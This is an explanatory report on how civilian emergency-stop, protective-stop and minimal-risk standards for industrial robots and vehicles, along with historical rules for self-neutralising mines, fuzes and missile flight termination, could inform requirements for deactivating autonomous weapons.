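# Civilian emergency-stop and minimal-risk standards as models for deactivating weapons

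## What a stopping rule has to settle

Most machines that can injure people have some way of stopping. A factory worker can halt a robot arm by hitting a red button, and a driverless car that can no longer cope with the road has to bring itself to rest. For many civilian machines like these, standards bodies and regulators have specified how quickly the motion must end, what the machine may do afterwards and what evidence its maker has to produce. Armed forces also want to be able to stop their weapons, especially those in which software chooses or pursues the target, but their policies require this without giving many details. The civilian rules are an obvious place to look for those details, although they expressly exclude weapons.

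In February 2020 the US Department of Defense announced, in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, that its AI would be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable in both combat and noncombat uses. The "governable" principle covers stopping in half a sentence. It commits the department to AI that does its job and can detect and avoid unintended consequences, with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The wording doesn't make clear whether that ability belongs to the department's people or to the AI system itself. According to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explained "governable" in almost the same terms, saying there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate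 the system.

The Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, went a little further in *AI Principles*, its 2019 draft of the principles. Its clause covered "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" of systems showing "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The department's final text omits both "human or automated" and "escalatory". The first omission matters more for engineering. According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the Board wanted systems that shut themselves off when they start to go wrong, because people cannot supervise every system all the time given the scale, speed and cost involved. The adopted wording permits automatic shutdown but does not require it. A contractor could claim to meet it with a switch on an operator's console, a timer, or software that monitors the rest of the software.

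The console switch would be useless on some weapons. The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. It is a small aircraft that searches for a target and then dives on it with a warhead, and it can reportedly do this even where jamming blocks radio control. Nobody can send such a weapon a stop command while the jamming lasts, so anything that stops it has to be on board already.

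The words "unintended behavior" are also a problem because, read literally, the principle does not cover a weapon that is working as intended but still needs to be stopped. A worker whose sleeve has caught in a lathe needs the stop button even though the lathe is working properly. Similarly, a commander may want to call off a missile that is on course if a bus pulls up at the target.

### Seven questions

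A rule that engineers can build to, and inspectors can test, has to answer at least these:

1. Who or what triggers the stop? It can begin with a person at a button, a sensor, a timer or the loss of a radio signal.
2. What does the stop cut? Candidates include the power to a motor, the fuel to an engine, the firing circuit of a weapon and the software's permission to pick targets. Cutting one may leave the others live.
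3. What end state counts as safe? "Stopped" may not be enough, and for some machines it is the wrong answer.
4. How fast must the machine get there? A stop that takes ten seconds is useless to someone one second away from the blade.
5. How reliably must the stop work? No mechanism works every time, so a serious rule has a limit on how often this one may fail.
6. Who checks? The maker can test its own product, or a laboratory, a government authority or the buyer can do it.
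7. Who may restart the machine, and after doing what? If the motion resumes as soon as someone releases the button, the person still inside the guard is in danger again.

These questions apply to stopping rules of any period, from a 1907 treaty on sea mines to the UN regulation of June 2026 on driverless cars. The "governable" principle settles none of them outright. The "reliable" principle comes closest, since it provides for testing and assurance across a system's whole life, but it specifies neither a failure rate nor an examiner. Newer American wording is looser. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, requires AI for national security to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and that action need not be a stop.

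The table of contents of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-1, 2025), the current international standard for industrial robots, lists separate clauses for the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop. Other clauses cover fault detection, limits on stopping time and distance, and the reset required before a restart. One annex covers how to measure stopping time and distance, and another, about 19 pages long, covers ways to verify and validate the design. A good answer to the seven questions takes about that much space, even for a robot arm that is usually bolted to the floor.

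### Emergency stops, protective stops and safe states

An emergency stop is triggered by a single human action, such as pressing a red button, to avert or reduce a danger. A protective stop is triggered by a safeguard without a human command. For example, a machine halts when someone's hand breaks a beam in a light curtain, a row of beams in front of the machine. The Defense Innovation Board meant this distinction when it wrote "human or automated". Factories commonly use both, since an emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger and a protective stop depends on the designer having foreseen it.

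Either kind of stop should leave the machine in a safe state, the condition it must reach and hold after a fault or a stop command so that it no longer endangers people. This is easy to specify for a bench saw. The danger is the moving blade, which the motor drives, so cutting the current removes the danger. A broken wire or blown fuse also cuts the current, so a designer can arrange for the likely faults to turn the saw off. Engineers call such a machine fail-safe. However, the blade keeps spinning for a while after the current is cut, and a saw stopped by a power cut must not restart when the power returns.

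An aircraft cannot be safely switched off in flight. If its engine stops, an aeroplane glides and soon comes down, and a quadcopter falls. The danger comes from an aircraft's height and speed as well as its fuel, and no switch can remove height or speed. Stopping an aircraft means giving it another task, such as flying to a runway. The crew or software must keep the controls, and usually the engine, working until it lands, which may take hours over an ocean. Designers therefore duplicate critical parts so that the aircraft can keep flying after one fails, a design usually called fail-operational.

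Many machines fall between the saw and the aircraft. A robot arm that loses power can sag, drop its load or keep a person pinned, so ISO 10218-1 has clauses on holding position, on loss of power and on moving the arm without its drives. IEC 60204-1, the electrical standard for machinery, sorts stops into three categories by whether power is cut immediately, cut after a controlled stop or left on. A car standing still in the fast lane of a motorway is also unsafe, and carmakers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable state a vehicle should reach when the trip cannot or should not continue.

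Weapons present two hazards, the vehicle and the attack. From here on, deactivation means making a weapon unable to attack, whether or not the vehicle or mount that carries it also stops. An operator who disarms the warhead of a loitering munition and lets the aircraft fly on has deactivated the weapon, but still has to land the aircraft. Saw-makers usually treat a machine as safe once its power is cut, but if the operator shuts off the munition's motor over a town while the fuze stays live, the vehicle stops and the weapon remains as dangerous as before.

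### Standards, regulations and certificates

Civilian stopping rules take several legal forms. A standard is a technical text that experts agree on, and following it is voluntary unless something else requires it. Committees of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, write such texts. Robot makers and installers, safety regulators, employers and trade unions all had the chance to help draft ISO 10218-1. A regulation is law issued by a legislature or public authority, and breaking it has legal consequences.

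A certificate is an examining body's statement that a particular product, design or company process meets the requirements of a particular text. Its value depends on how demanding those requirements are and how independent the examiner is. A company can hold a certificate for a standard that no law obliges it to follow, and it can comply with a regulation without a certificate where the law lets makers declare conformity themselves.

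Standards acquire legal force in a few ways. The European Union has the most systematic method. EU law sets out "essential requirements" in general terms, and standards bodies work out the detail. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding essential requirements. A maker may take another route but must then show that its own solution is good enough, so in practice most have a strong reason to follow the standard. European standards bodies approved their edition of ISO 10218-1 in January 2025 in connection with the Machinery Directive, the EU's law on machine safety, and their members must adopt it unaltered as a national standard. That adoption does not by itself make the standard binding. Elsewhere, a legislature may write a standard into law by name. A buyer can also put a standard into a contract, which obliges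 the seller to comply even if the law does not.

### Weapons fall outside the civilian rules

None of these routes covers weapons by itself. ISO 10218-1:2025 excludes "military (defence)" and "law enforcement" uses from its scope. It also excludes airborne robots, so an armed drone falls outside the standard on two grounds. Article 2(3) of the EU's 2024 AI Act similarly excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private company.

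The robot standard's exclusion makes some engineering sense. The standard is written for a workplace that keeps the public out and admits only working adults. Everyone near the robot wants the stop to work, so anyone should be able to reach the button. Near a weapon, some people may want to press it to win the battle. The June memorandum guards against this, and against interference by suppliers, by requiring government bodies to ensure that no adversary or commercial entity can disable an AI system on which service members depend. This partly answers the question of who may trigger the stop, by ruling out two groups.

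Civilian practice can therefore be applied to weapons only by analogy, by contract or through new military rules. Analogy is the weakest of the three because it binds nobody, but most of the thinking so far has relied on it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that watches over the Geneva Conventions, drew on civilian robots and vehicles in a 2019 report on human control of weapons.

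A defence ministry could already use a contract to require an arms maker to meet the reliability part of a machine-safety standard, even if the standard excludes weapons. The American government is currently using contracts for other purposes. In January, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services, so that suppliers cannot restrict lawful military applications.

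New military rules would be the most direct route, and several are under way. The June memorandum gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Senators Coons and Reed have proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would set requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons. Whether a requirement is in a policy or a statute matters because the January strategy creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements unless they are in a statute. The strategy also lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to fast fielding. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that this approach turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception. The strategy neither repeats nor withdraws the 2020 principles, but it orders officials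 to align existing AI guidance with the strategy.

A federal audit offers some evidence of how much weight such guidance carries inside the department. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets of responsible AI, which grew out of the earlier ethical principles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked ten officials about ten AI projects and published the results in October 2026. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day", said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some of the ten were still at an early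 stage.

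## Weapons required to become harmless, 1907 to the 1990s

Governments put time limits on weapons more than a century before the Pentagon wrote its "governable" principle. An early example was the contact mine, a floating charge that explodes when any ship's hull touches it. In October 1907, a peace conference at The Hague produced the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, usually called Hague Convention VIII, which came into force in January 1910. According to its preamble, in the U.S. State Department's published text, banning these mines was impossible at the time, so the convention was meant to make them less of a threat to peaceful shipping.

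### Sea mines and torpedoes

Under Article 1, an unanchored mine must become harmless within one hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose from its mooring, and a torpedo must become harmless if it misses its target.

These limits all take effect at about the point where the owner loses track of the weapon. While an anchored mine stays put, its owner can warn ships away, and if belligerents stop watching the danger zone, Article 3 obliges them to announce it as soon as military needs allow. A mine that has snapped its cable or a spent torpedo that is still afloat could be anywhere. The convention lets designers choose the mechanism. For example, the pull of the mooring cable could hold a switch in the armed position, so that a broken cable disarms the mine much as a blown fuse stops a saw.

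The treaty's other requirements are weaker. For mines still on their moorings, belligerents promise only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within "a limited time". States that lacked suitable mines had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", with no deadline. Article 7 weakened the convention most. It makes the convention apply only if every belligerent has joined, so if one state that hasn't joined enters a war, the others are no longer bound. According to the legal article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907. It also doesn't cover influence mines, the modern type that a passing ship can set off without touching them. The article nevertheless concludes that the convention has influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their practice.

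### Land mines that expire

*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), part of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, sets much more exact limits for land mines. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, its Technical Annex allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 to still function as a mine after 120 days.

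Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them activate. By day 30 at least 9,000 must have self-destructed, which leaves up to 1,000 on the ground. By day 120 no more than ten may still be able to explode when stepped on. If the self-destruct mechanism fails 10% of the time, the most allowed, a back-up has to disable 99 out of every 100 mines it misses (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). If the self-destruct mechanism fails only 1% of the time, a back-up that works nine times in ten would be enough.

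The protocol requires the back-up to work differently. Self-destruction requires a timer to run out, a circuit to fire and a detonator to work, and if any of these steps fails the mine may stay live. Self-deactivation means that a component the mine needs runs out irreversibly. The protocol's example is a battery, which goes flat without any mechanism having to work. A second timer might share the first one's faults, perhaps because both came from the same bad batch, and then the multiplication above would no longer hold. Early battery failure also tends to be safe, because it disables a mine that needs the battery to fire as well as the self-destruct mechanism.

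However, up to 990 dead mines, still full of explosive, may lie among the ten live ones. A farmer cannot tell them apart, so somebody still has to clear the field.

Some mines carry an anti-handling device, a second trigger that sets off the mine when someone tampers with it. The protocol also bans any self-deactivating mine whose anti-handling device can still work after the mine has deactivated. Otherwise a maker could design a mine that shuts off its main trigger but leaves the second one live.

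The two limits have wide exceptions. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines are exempt if the army fences, marks and watches the minefield and clears it before leaving. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", with no required percentages. States could also defer compliance for existing stocks for up to nine years, and Belarus made a declaration under that provision in 2004, according to Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The biggest weakness is that the annex requires mines to be "designed and constructed" to meet the limits but specifies no test method, sample size or outside examiner. States must report annually, but they can choose which of several topics to cover.

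### How often self-destruct mechanisms failed

Field records are patchy, and both sides have disputed them. American forces reportedly scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At the expected dud rate of 0.01%, about 12 should have failed. *Lessons Learned Using Landmines in War with Iraq*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, says that GAO, the congressional auditor, found a higher rate. GAO's 2002 report lists the scatterable mines and other unexploded munitions that a clearance contractor found in one sector of the Kuwaiti battlefield. POGO also cites other government studies that put the dud rate of RAAM, an artillery-fired anti-tank mine, at 7% to over 10%. If the 7% rate had applied to all 118,000 mines, more than 8,000 would have failed.

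The U.S. Department of Defense objected that GAO's auditors had mixed up land mines with unexploded bomblets from other weapons in their draft, and so implied that American mines failed more often than they did. That objection is reasonable for a count of everything left on a battlefield, but it doesn't refute the separate RAAM studies. A failure rate of 7% would satisfy the protocol's 30-day limit if that limit applied to anti-tank mines, but it would still be 700 times the rate the planners had expected.

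A worse case is MOPMS, a portable box that ejects mines on command. Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning against mines at the time, reported, citing a press account of court documents, that 40% of the MOPMS anti-personnel mines were hazardous duds. Production ended in 1993 amid lawsuits, at a cost of $4,180 per mine. Scientists on the programme could not build a device that tested the self-destruct mechanism in every mine with complete accuracy, which may be the more useful detail. A factory can press the emergency-stop button on each robot before shipping it, but fully testing a self-destruct mechanism destroys the mine, so the maker can only test samples.

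Dud rates measured on samples can also be misleading. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* reports that an Army test of rockets that scatter bomblets found 23% duds. The testers had cooled those rockets to −25°F (about −32°C), and the Army had not repeated the test at temperatures like those in the Gulf. The auditors warned that dud rates in combat may differ from those in factory acceptance tests, but they had no better measure.

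### Fuzes that start out safe

A fuze, the device that sets off a warhead, has to go from harmless to dangerous, the reverse of a self-destructing mine, and must not do so too early. Redington (2024) traces fuze safety rules back through a series of accidents in *Proving Fuze Safety*, a US Army briefing. Fuzes of the First World War mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to going off by accident. Designers in the Second World War began to require two independent signs of a real launch before a fuze could arm.

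The American standard MIL-STD-1316 turned this into a detailed rule. Edition E, in the copy hosted by Integrated Publishing, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent accidental arming alone. A different physical condition must release each feature, and at least one must respond to something that happens only after launch has begun. In an artillery shell, these conditions could be the acceleration of firing and the spin from the barrel. Dropping the shell off a lorry might imitate the acceleration but not the spin. The fuze must also delay arming until the munition is a safe distance away, and it must be impossible to arm an assembled fuze by hand.

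The limits on failure get looser as the munition moves away. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E* allows the safety system to fail in no more than one fuze in a million before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence. For munitions fired from a tube, the limit on premature arming is one in 10,000 before the munition leaves the tube and one in 1,000 from then until safe separation. Redington gives the same limits for the 2017 edition F, which the department revalidated in 2023.

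Engineers cannot fire a million fuzes to check the failure rate, so they draw a fault tree, a diagram of every combination of faults that could cause an accident, and assign each component a probability of failure. When an accident requires two faults together, they multiply the probabilities. Two features that each fail once in 1,000 uses would fail together once in a million uses, but only if the failures are independent. Redington acknowledges that the inputs rest partly on "conservative engineering judgment" and that the result is only as reliable as the assumptions.

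Army review-board guidance puts the failure probability of software and microprocessor logic at around 100%. An analyst can then ignore how the software might fail, as long as a separate mechanism with a low failure rate still stands between it and the explosive. The same method would suit a weapon that picks its own targets, because a reviewer could assume the targeting software will fail and ask what else would keep the warhead from detonating. The armed services already have boards for this kind of review, and these boards insist on knowing exactly how a fuze works, including any parts the maker would prefer to keep secret.

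After launch, the fuze rules overlap with the older mine rules. The U.S. Department of Defense requires fuzes in torpedoes and sea mines to "sterilise" themselves, or permanently lose the ability to fire, after specified events and times or once they can no longer work reliably. Whether other munitions must self-destruct depends on the needs of the particular system. Electrical fuzes must lose their firing energy within 30 minutes of the end of their arming life or of a fuze failure. None of these requirements gives an operator a way to deactivate an armed munition that is working normally.

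### Missiles destroyed by radio

A missile that veers off course during a test could reach a town, so the range safety office may require a flight termination system, separate equipment that ends the flight on command. The Range Commanders Council, a body that represents the ranges, sets out the rules for American ranges in its *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), or RCC 319.

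Someone on the ground sends two radio commands, first to arm the system and then to terminate the flight. A receiver on the missile passes the second command directly to the devices that end the flight. Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between command and action. The termination system must work independently of everything else on board, so that a crashed guidance computer cannot block it. No single fault may disable it, which usually means it needs two separate chains of equipment, each with its own power source. Makers can add fail-safe circuits that end the flight automatically if power drops or the radio signal disappears. Some systems use an onboard computer in place of the human command.

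The system as a whole needs a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95% confidence. Roughly, its maker must be 95% sure it would work at least 999 times in 1,000. Proving this by testing alone would take thousands of trials, so the Range Commanders Council treats the target as met if the maker follows the standard's rules on design, component testing and pre-flight checks. Range safety staff must approve the design, and they operate the control console. The missile's owner may not activate the system without their approval.

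On a range, destruction is the safe state because a missile, like an aircraft, cannot just stop, and it may reach people while its motor burns. The termination system therefore has to end the thrust and make the debris fall where it endangers no protected area. NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* describes explosive charges that would cut open the motor casing of each Space Shuttle solid rocket booster along 70% of its length. Unmanned aircraft may instead use their control surfaces to make themselves unable to glide. Termination is irrevocable in both cases, and it is safe only because the range has kept people away from where the pieces might land.

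Operational missiles usually lack this equipment, partly because nobody has cleared the ground beneath them in combat. RCC 319 applies only where a range safety office asks for a termination system. The hardware also takes up space, and test missiles often carry it where the warhead would go. An enemy could attack the system by jamming its radio signal. If the missile destroyed itself whenever it lost the signal, jamming would bring it down; if it did not, jamming could block a genuine command to stop. A range accepts some unnecessary terminations to protect the public, but an army under attack may not be able to accept them.

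### The seven questions answered

| Question | Hague VIII, 1907 | Mine protocol, 1996 | Fuzes, MIL-STD-1316 | Test ranges, RCC 319 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | Loss of control, a broken mooring or a miss | A timer, then exhaustion of a component | Safe from the start; launch conditions release the safeties | Radio command or automatic circuit |
| What does it cut? | Unspecified | The whole mine, or a part it needs to fire | Arming | Thrust and lift |
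| What is the safe state? | "Harmless", undefined | Destroyed or unable to function | Unarmed | Destroyed or falling clear of people |
| How fast? | Within an hour if unanchored; at once if adrift | 30 days, then 120 days | Safe until separation | About 250 milliseconds |
| How reliable? | No figure | 90%, then 99.9% | One failure in 1,000,000, loosening to one in 1,000 | 0.999 at 95% confidence |
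| Who checks? | Nobody named | Each state checks itself | Armed services' safety boards | Range safety office |
| Who may restart it? | Not covered | Nobody | No manual arming | Nobody |

Outside reviewers check only the rules that protect a weapon's own side or people nearby at home. The fuze limits apply only until "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection", and RCC 319 covers only the part of the flight for which the range is responsible. The mine rules protect other people, often after the army has left, and each state judges its own compliance with them.

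## Emergency stops for industrial machines, from the 1990s to the 2025 revision

A person in danger from a factory machine usually stands close to it, so the maker can put a stop button within reach. Factories are therefore among the easier places to write stopping rules for, and engineers have written very detailed ones since the 1990s. Most of these rules are in four standards. IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines the ways of stopping a machine's motors. ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop, ISO 13855 covers the distance between a safeguard and the danger, and ISO 10218 covers industrial robots.

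### One robot arm, three kinds of stop

Suppose a robot arm is swinging a 20 kg casting from a conveyor to a pallet. Electric motors turn its joints, and a gripper holds the casting. Each joint has a brake that a spring pushes shut and an electric current holds open, so the brake closes if the current fails.

IEC 60204-1 has three stop categories, which Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, defines by what happens to the power. In a category 0 stop, a robot arm's motors lose power immediately. The brakes close while the arm is still moving, and brakes and friction bring it to rest, possibly off its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, the controller uses the motors to slow the arm along its path, then cuts the power once the arm is still. A category 2 stop is the same, except that the power stays on and the motors hold the arm up.

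| Stop | Motor power | Brakes | Casting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Goes off at once | Close while the arm is moving | Swings hard; falls if the gripper loses power too |
| Category 1 | Goes off once the arm is still | Close once the arm is still | Slows smoothly; can still fall if the gripper then loses power |
| Category 2 | Stays on | Can stay open | Stays in the gripper, with the motors carrying the weight |

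The first edition of ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (1996), and the second (2006) require an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. Both categories end with the power off, so a software fault cannot restart the motor. A category 2 stop would leave the machine powered and under the command of its controller, which may be what failed.

The maker chooses between categories 0 and 1 through a risk assessment. Category 0 relies on fewer parts. Category 1 suits loads such as a heavy spindle, which could coast for a long time without its motor to slow it. The controlled part of a category 1 stop can fail, so designers commonly add a timer that cuts the power anyway after a set delay.

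"Power off" here means that the motor's drive blocks the current that turns the motor, while the supply cable stays live. The motor cannot move the arm, but an electrician who opens the cabinet can still get a shock. IEC (2016) revised the standard's clause on stopping, including the requirements for this function, called "safe torque off".

### When cutting the power is dangerous

A vertical axis falls when its motor loses power, unless something else holds it. A brake helps but takes time to close. A freely falling load drops about 5 cm if the brake takes 0.1 seconds (½ × 9.81 × 0.1² ≈ 0.05 m) and about 20 cm if it takes 0.2 seconds, which is enough to crush a hand underneath.

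Robots that run on fluid pressure can fail in a similar way. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for inspectors at OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, warns that a robot's arm can fall on a worker if a hydraulic line bursts and loses pressure. It also lists gripper failure as one way a robot can throw an object at someone. According to OSHA, electric robots stop faster and more safely in an emergency than hydraulic or pneumatic ones.

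An emergency stop has to remove power from whatever moves dangerously, but some of the equipment that holds or brakes may need to stay on. A magnetic chuck, for example, holds a steel part in place during work such as grinding. If the chuck is an electromagnet and loses its current while the grinding wheel is still spinning, the wheel can fling the part across the workshop. All three editions of ISO 13850 note that magnetic chucks and braking devices may need to keep working during an emergency stop. Alternatively, the designer can use a holding device that needs no power to hold, such as a gripper that a spring closes and only compressed air can open.

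### The emergency stop from 1996 to 2015

ISO based its 1996 emergency-stop standard on a European one from 1992. A single human action starts the stop, such as pushing a mushroom-shaped button or pulling a rope that runs along a conveyor. The stop must override all other functions in every operating mode, but it must not disable anything designed to release trapped people.

The button has to stay in after it is released, which engineers call latching. ISO also required that the button not latch without sending the stop command. Otherwise a worker could push it halfway, see it stay down and reach into a machine that was still running. If the device fails, stopping takes priority over latching. In an electrical button, the moving part can force the contacts apart directly, so the stop does not depend on a spring. A rope that snaps must also stop the machine, although ISO allowed other measures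 where this was hard, as in open-cast mines.

Resetting an emergency-stop button only removes that button's block on starting the machine. If two workers each press a button because a colleague has fallen against the machine, it can't start again until both buttons are reset. Even then, somebody must give a separate start command. If the stop is triggered by pulling a rope, the person who resets it should be able to see the rope's whole length, since the reason for the stop may be a colleague at the far end.

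The second edition lists manual reset and mechanical latching as its main changes, although the first edition already had versions of both. ISO also added a requirement that makers design the stop so that an operator can decide to use it without thinking about the consequences, and this less prominent change may matter more. A worker who has to wonder whether pressing the button will drop a casting on somebody will hesitate. The designer therefore has to work out the consequences beforehand and choose a stop that is acceptable whenever anyone presses the button. After one press, the machine must complete the stop without further help from anyone.

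The third and current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), added the "span of control", the predetermined section of machinery that a given button stops. A button that stops a whole production line may create new hazards elsewhere on the line, but if the line is divided into several spans, a worker may press the wrong button. ISO also wrote separate clauses for portable control stations, including one on resetting cableless stations.

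In every edition, the emergency stop supplements guards and other safeguards but does not replace them. The 1996 text calls it a "backup measure", and the later editions call it a "complementary protective measure". If someone takes one second to notice the danger and reach the button, an arm moving at 2 m/s travels two metres before the stop begins. The 2015 edition adds a warning that the emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. After pressing the button, a mechanic who climbs into the machine is protected from a restart only by a latch that any passer-by can release, so he needs to disconnect the power and lock the switch.

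ISO 13850 does not apply to hand-held machines or to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, so their designers have to find a safe response outside the standard.

### Protective stops and the safety distance

A protective stop removes the delay of human judgement, but the machine still takes time to halt. A hand that breaks a light curtain's beam keeps moving during that time, so the curtain has to be far enough from the machine's dangerous parts that they stop before the hand reaches them.

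The traditional formula for this distance is S = K × T + C. K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total time from detection until the danger has ended, and C is an allowance for how far part of the body can get past the safeguard before the safeguard reacts. If T is 0.5 s, someone walking towards the machine at 1.6 m/s covers 0.8 m, so the curtain has to be at least 0.8 m plus C away.

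The current edition of ISO 13855 keeps this basic form but splits the allowance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, gives the 2024 formula:

S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z

D<sub>DS</sub> is the reaching distance, formerly called the intrusion allowance. Z is a supplement for conditions such as measurement error or brakes that weaken with age. K is 1,600 mm/s for walking and 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand or arm. If the hand speed gives a distance of more than 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with the walking speed, but may not go below 500 mm. No distance may be less than 100 mm.

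Suppose the reaching distance is 100 mm and Z is zero. With a response time of 0.22 s, the hand speed gives 540 mm (2,000 × 0.22 + 100). The walking speed gives 452 mm, which the designer must round up to 500 mm. With a response time of 0.5 s, the hand speed gives 1,100 mm and the walking speed 900 mm, so 900 mm is enough.

The result is only as accurate as T, which includes the reaction time of the safety electronics, the machine's stopping time and a tolerance. According to Pilz, a designer who measures T has to use the highest of ten readings. An average would leave too little distance whenever the machine stopped more slowly than usual. If worn brakes later lengthen the stop from 0.5 s to 0.7 s, a walking person gets another 32 cm closer before the machine stops.

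The 2024 edition also covers machines that travel towards the person. Its formula adds a term, S<sub>M</sub>, for the distance the machine travels before it stops. For example, a mobile robot driving at 1 m/s might react in 0.1 s and then brake evenly to a halt in 0.4 s. It would travel 10 cm before braking and 20 cm while braking, so S<sub>M</sub> is 30 cm. The person covers 80 cm in the same half second, so the robot must detect the person at least 1.1 m away, plus the two allowances.

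These figures rest on assumptions about people. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies to the protection of people aged 14 and over. It describes the approach speeds as proven by practical experience. It also excludes hazards that a machine emits, such as radiation and ejected material; a curtain can stop a saw before a hand reaches the blade, but it can't stop a splinter the saw has already thrown.

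Once a person has walked all the way through the light curtain, the beams may be clear again, and a colleague could restart the machine without seeing anyone inside. Where a person can get completely inside, the same ISO standard requires extra measures against an unexpected restart. Unless other sensors detect people there, the designer must also place the reset control where nobody can reach it from inside.

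### Accidents around robots

Accident records support ISO's view that a stop button is not enough, though they contain little information about how often the buttons fail. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 cases from 2009 to 2019 in which industrial robots in Korea injured operators. The robot caught or crushed the person in 52% of these cases, and another 36% were collisions.

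About 46% of the accidents happened during operation, typically when something unusual was happening. Lee and colleagues cite workers removing foreign material without stopping the robot properly, checking products, or dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moved. Another 43% happened during maintenance, and the remaining 11% during installation or preparation. People in these situations have often gone past the guards on purpose. They need the robot to stay stopped while they work, so latching, restart protection and a locked power switch matter at least as much to them as a fast stop.

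The researchers attributed 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour, which includes entering dangerous places. This may place too much blame on the workers. If a worker could reach a moving robot to clear a jam, the guard also failed to keep him out, or the stop was so inconvenient that he avoided using it, and a designer can fix both problems.

CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985) describes the death of a worker at a pinch point between the back of a moving robot and a fixed pole. The investigators knew of no earlier robot-related death in the United States, although a robot had killed a worker at a Ford plant in 1979. They judged that the barrier around the robot was probably less effective at keeping out people who meant to enter than those who strayed in. Neither the operator nor his colleagues seemed to have recognised the danger of the pole.

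A person pinned by a robot may be unable to reach an emergency-stop button. If a colleague pushes one, the arm may freeze in place and keep pressing on the person. This is why ISO 13850 requires that an emergency stop not interfere with the means of releasing trapped people, and why robot makers must provide a way to move the arm without its drives.

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe-injury reports to OSHA, recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs, and measures to limit finger amputations. A sensor that detects only a whole person may react after the fingers are between the parts. In the distance formula, this means a longer reach past the safeguard, which the designer has to offset with more space.

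### The robot standard from 2011 to 2025

ISO 10218 applies the general rules to industrial robots. Part 1 is for robot makers, and Part 2 is for the integrators who combine a robot with grippers, conveyors and fences into a working installation. Experts from more than 20 countries spent close to eight years on the 2025 revision, according to IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026). The new Part 2 has three times as many pages as the previous version.

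Much of the added length comes from spelling out safety functions. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025) says the purpose is to make requirements "more explicit rather than implied". The 2011 edition set a single level of reliability for the safety-related control functions. The new edition lists the functions separately and gives each a default performance level, a grade from a to e for how dependably it works.

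In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, says that Part 2 by default requires level d for the protective stop and the less demanding level c for the emergency stop. The difference makes sense if the emergency stop is a back-up, because the protective stop has to work every time someone steps through the light curtain. A designer may depart from the defaults, but then has to carry out and document a more thorough risk assessment.

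Robots must also have a reduced-speed function that limits them to 250 mm/s or less. At that speed an arm moves at most 12.5 cm in half a second, which gives a technician working nearby a better chance to step back.

The revision also made the "normal stop" a safety function. Workers use it at the end of a shift, for example, and it should halt the robot without releasing the load. According to IBF Solutions, another purpose is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If the emergency stop is the only convenient way to stop a robot, people will press it at the end of a shift. Routine category 0 stops wear the brakes, and colleagues get used to seeing the emergency stop pressed when nothing is wrong.

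Part 2 also absorbed a separate 2016 specification on robots that share a space with people. One of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, makes the robot slow or stop as a person comes near. Another, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits its pressure and force. The limits differ depending on whether the robot pushes a body part away or clamps it against something.

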